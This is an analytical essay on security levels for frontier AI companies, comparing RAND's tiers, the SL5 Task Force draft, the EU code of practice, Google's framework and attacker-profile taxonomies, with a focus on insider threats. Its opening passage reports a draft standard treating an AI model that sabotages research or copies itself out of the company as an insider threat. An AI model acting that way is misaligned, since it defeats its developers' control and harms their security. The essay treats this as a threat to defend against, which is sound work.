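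The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, has drafted a standard for that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adopts RAND's description of an OC5 operation and lists insiders among the operation's means of attack. It counts an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company as another kind of insider. Such a model has no budget or staff of its own, so it would be hard to place on a scale of resources. The draft contains no measures specifically for this threat, but Thiergart and colleagues expect many of the defences against states to work against it too.

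The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels according to their access to protected models and critical infrastructure, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each step. Only people at the highest level may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and even they need a second person with them. A company can apply these levels without judging how a researcher compares with a state, because the levels depend only on what the researcher can reach.

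Even at SL5, the design depends on which threats a company wants to guard against. Thiergart and colleagues would apply one set of building rules to a company that mainly fears the theft of weights and encryption keys, and another to one that also fears sabotage or the theft of research methods. They also doubt whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. A company may therefore meet most of the technical requirements for SL5 and still be vulnerable to an employee recruited by an attacker.

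The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code under which companies define tiers for the risk a model poses and describe the safety and security measures each tier would require. These tiers rank models rather than attackers. The institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) quotes another measure, which has companies state which attackers their security is meant to stop.

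ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* says this list must include insiders, such as the company's own staff, and that the code sets four requirements for dealing with them, beginning with background checks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also counts protection against insiders among the measures the code expects, although the right measures depend on the company's stated goal. A company that follows the code therefore can't put off insider defences by choosing a modest level of security, as it could if it simply adopted SL2.

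Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out several levels of security measures so that the company can match them to a model's risk. An online review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reports that in April 2026 Google raised its standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which consists of RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google thus added insider controls without adopting the whole next level, which is roughly what the company in the example should do.

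Ranking attackers can mislead, as the previous version of Google's policy shows. The policy said that the people who would gain most from a model's help with chemical or biological weapons have low to medium resources, and so were unlikely to be as capable of theft as an OC3 group. That may be true of their hacking, but OC3 also includes insiders, who may have hardly any resources. An insider could steal a model and pass it to people seeking these weapons.

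Insiders and well-resourced criminals are almost exactly the attackers RAND names for SL3, so readers who go by the 2 in the new label may underestimate the security Google is aiming for. The level is only a recommendation, and Google may accept different security if it judges that adequate, for example because it matches what is applied to other models of similar capability. If every developer judged adequacy by that comparison, they could all stay at the same low level.

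### Profiles instead of tiers

A company could drop the tiers and profile each attacker it fears. Zhang's taxonomy, which rates attackers on six attributes, is the most developed recent proposal of this kind for AI. It is meant to help developers test whether a model would be useful to someone planning an attack, so a company would have to adapt it before using it to prevent theft.

Zhang illustrates the method with two attackers. One is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone for months with a university laboratory, good knowledge of biology and almost no money. The other is a gang of five criminals with more money and better technical skills, but less knowledge of their target and only days to spend on it. Zhang considers them broadly similar in overall capability but recommends different tests for each. Putting both in a single tier for "moderately capable" attackers would hide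 how they differ.

The same approach could help a company choose defences. It could use copy-resistant interfaces against a researcher who has access but no hacking skill, and software updates and network monitoring against a skilled gang without access. It could then combine the measures against every attacker on its list, as RAND did for SL3, without ranking the attackers.

However, Zhang's six attributes would not capture the difference between the aggrieved researcher and a state team. The taxonomy places an insider's access in the second of its four infrastructure tiers, below an organisation that runs large facilities of its own. If the state team included a few good AI specialists, it would match or beat the researcher on all six attributes, so its profile would dominate the researcher's even though the team still couldn't open the files. To prevent this, a company would have to add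 an attribute for access to the specific target.

Zhang designed the taxonomy so that users can add attributes, but a seventh attribute with five tiers would raise the number of possible profiles from 12,500 to 62,500. Nobody would write a separate list of defences for each profile, so a company would have to choose a few, and its protection would depend on which ones it chose. A company using RAND's five levels doesn't have to choose profiles.

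Profiles can also make companies harder to compare. Suppose one company protects itself against insiders and criminal gangs, and another against foreign hackers but not its own staff. A regulator can't say which is more secure without knowing who is likely to attack. If one company is at SL3 and the other at SL4, the regulator at least knows that the SL4 company has every measure the SL3 company has.

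Zhang uses the argument from comparability against its proponents. If developers make different, unstated assumptions about attackers, their results only appear comparable, and a shared list of attributes would expose the disagreement. As a warning, Zhang cites a study of six agencies that rate companies on environmental and social performance. Each agency had chosen its own attributes, and the correlations between their ratings ranged from only 0.38 to 0.71.

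AI companies' policies suggest that the danger is real. Zhang surveyed twelve developers and found that one described an attacker with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Others wrote only about "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and some described no attacker at all. The EU code's approach could be just as vague if companies use labels like these to meet it. A shared set of attributes would help most here, because a regulator could ask how much money and time a "well-resourced" attacker has.

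### How far RAND's advice answers its critics

RAND can answer critics of its categories by noting that it advises readers to adjust defences where the fit is poor, and publishes its scores partly to help them do so. It says the benchmarks should inform a security team's decisions, not replace them, and are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It also calls its later levels for research know-how "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

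This is a good answer for a company planning its own security. A team that knows about the disgruntled researcher can add the insider controls at once, and RAND doesn't tell it to wait until SL3. Some critics treat the levels as a fixed sequence of purchases, which RAND didn't propose.

The reply is weaker when other people rely on the number. If a company announces that a model has SL2 protection, a customer or regulator can't tell whether the company has adjusted for insiders. RAND introduced the levels partly because organisations that defined their own needs reached very different results, and every private adjustment brings back some of that problem. The scores also give limited help to a team that wants to adjust for insiders, because RAND didn't score insiders separately from crime syndicates.

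Adding insider controls to SL2 leaves all of SL2 in place, so the number still guarantees a minimum. But the label becomes less reliable if a company keeps it after removing measures because it believes no state is interested, and the company has a financial reason to believe this. RAND could have limited the problem by advising companies to treat each level as a minimum and to publish any measures they add and the attackers they have in mind. An outsider could then check a claim such as "SL2, plus the SL3 controls against insiders" item by item, which is impossible if the company says only that it has adapted the levels to its own threats.
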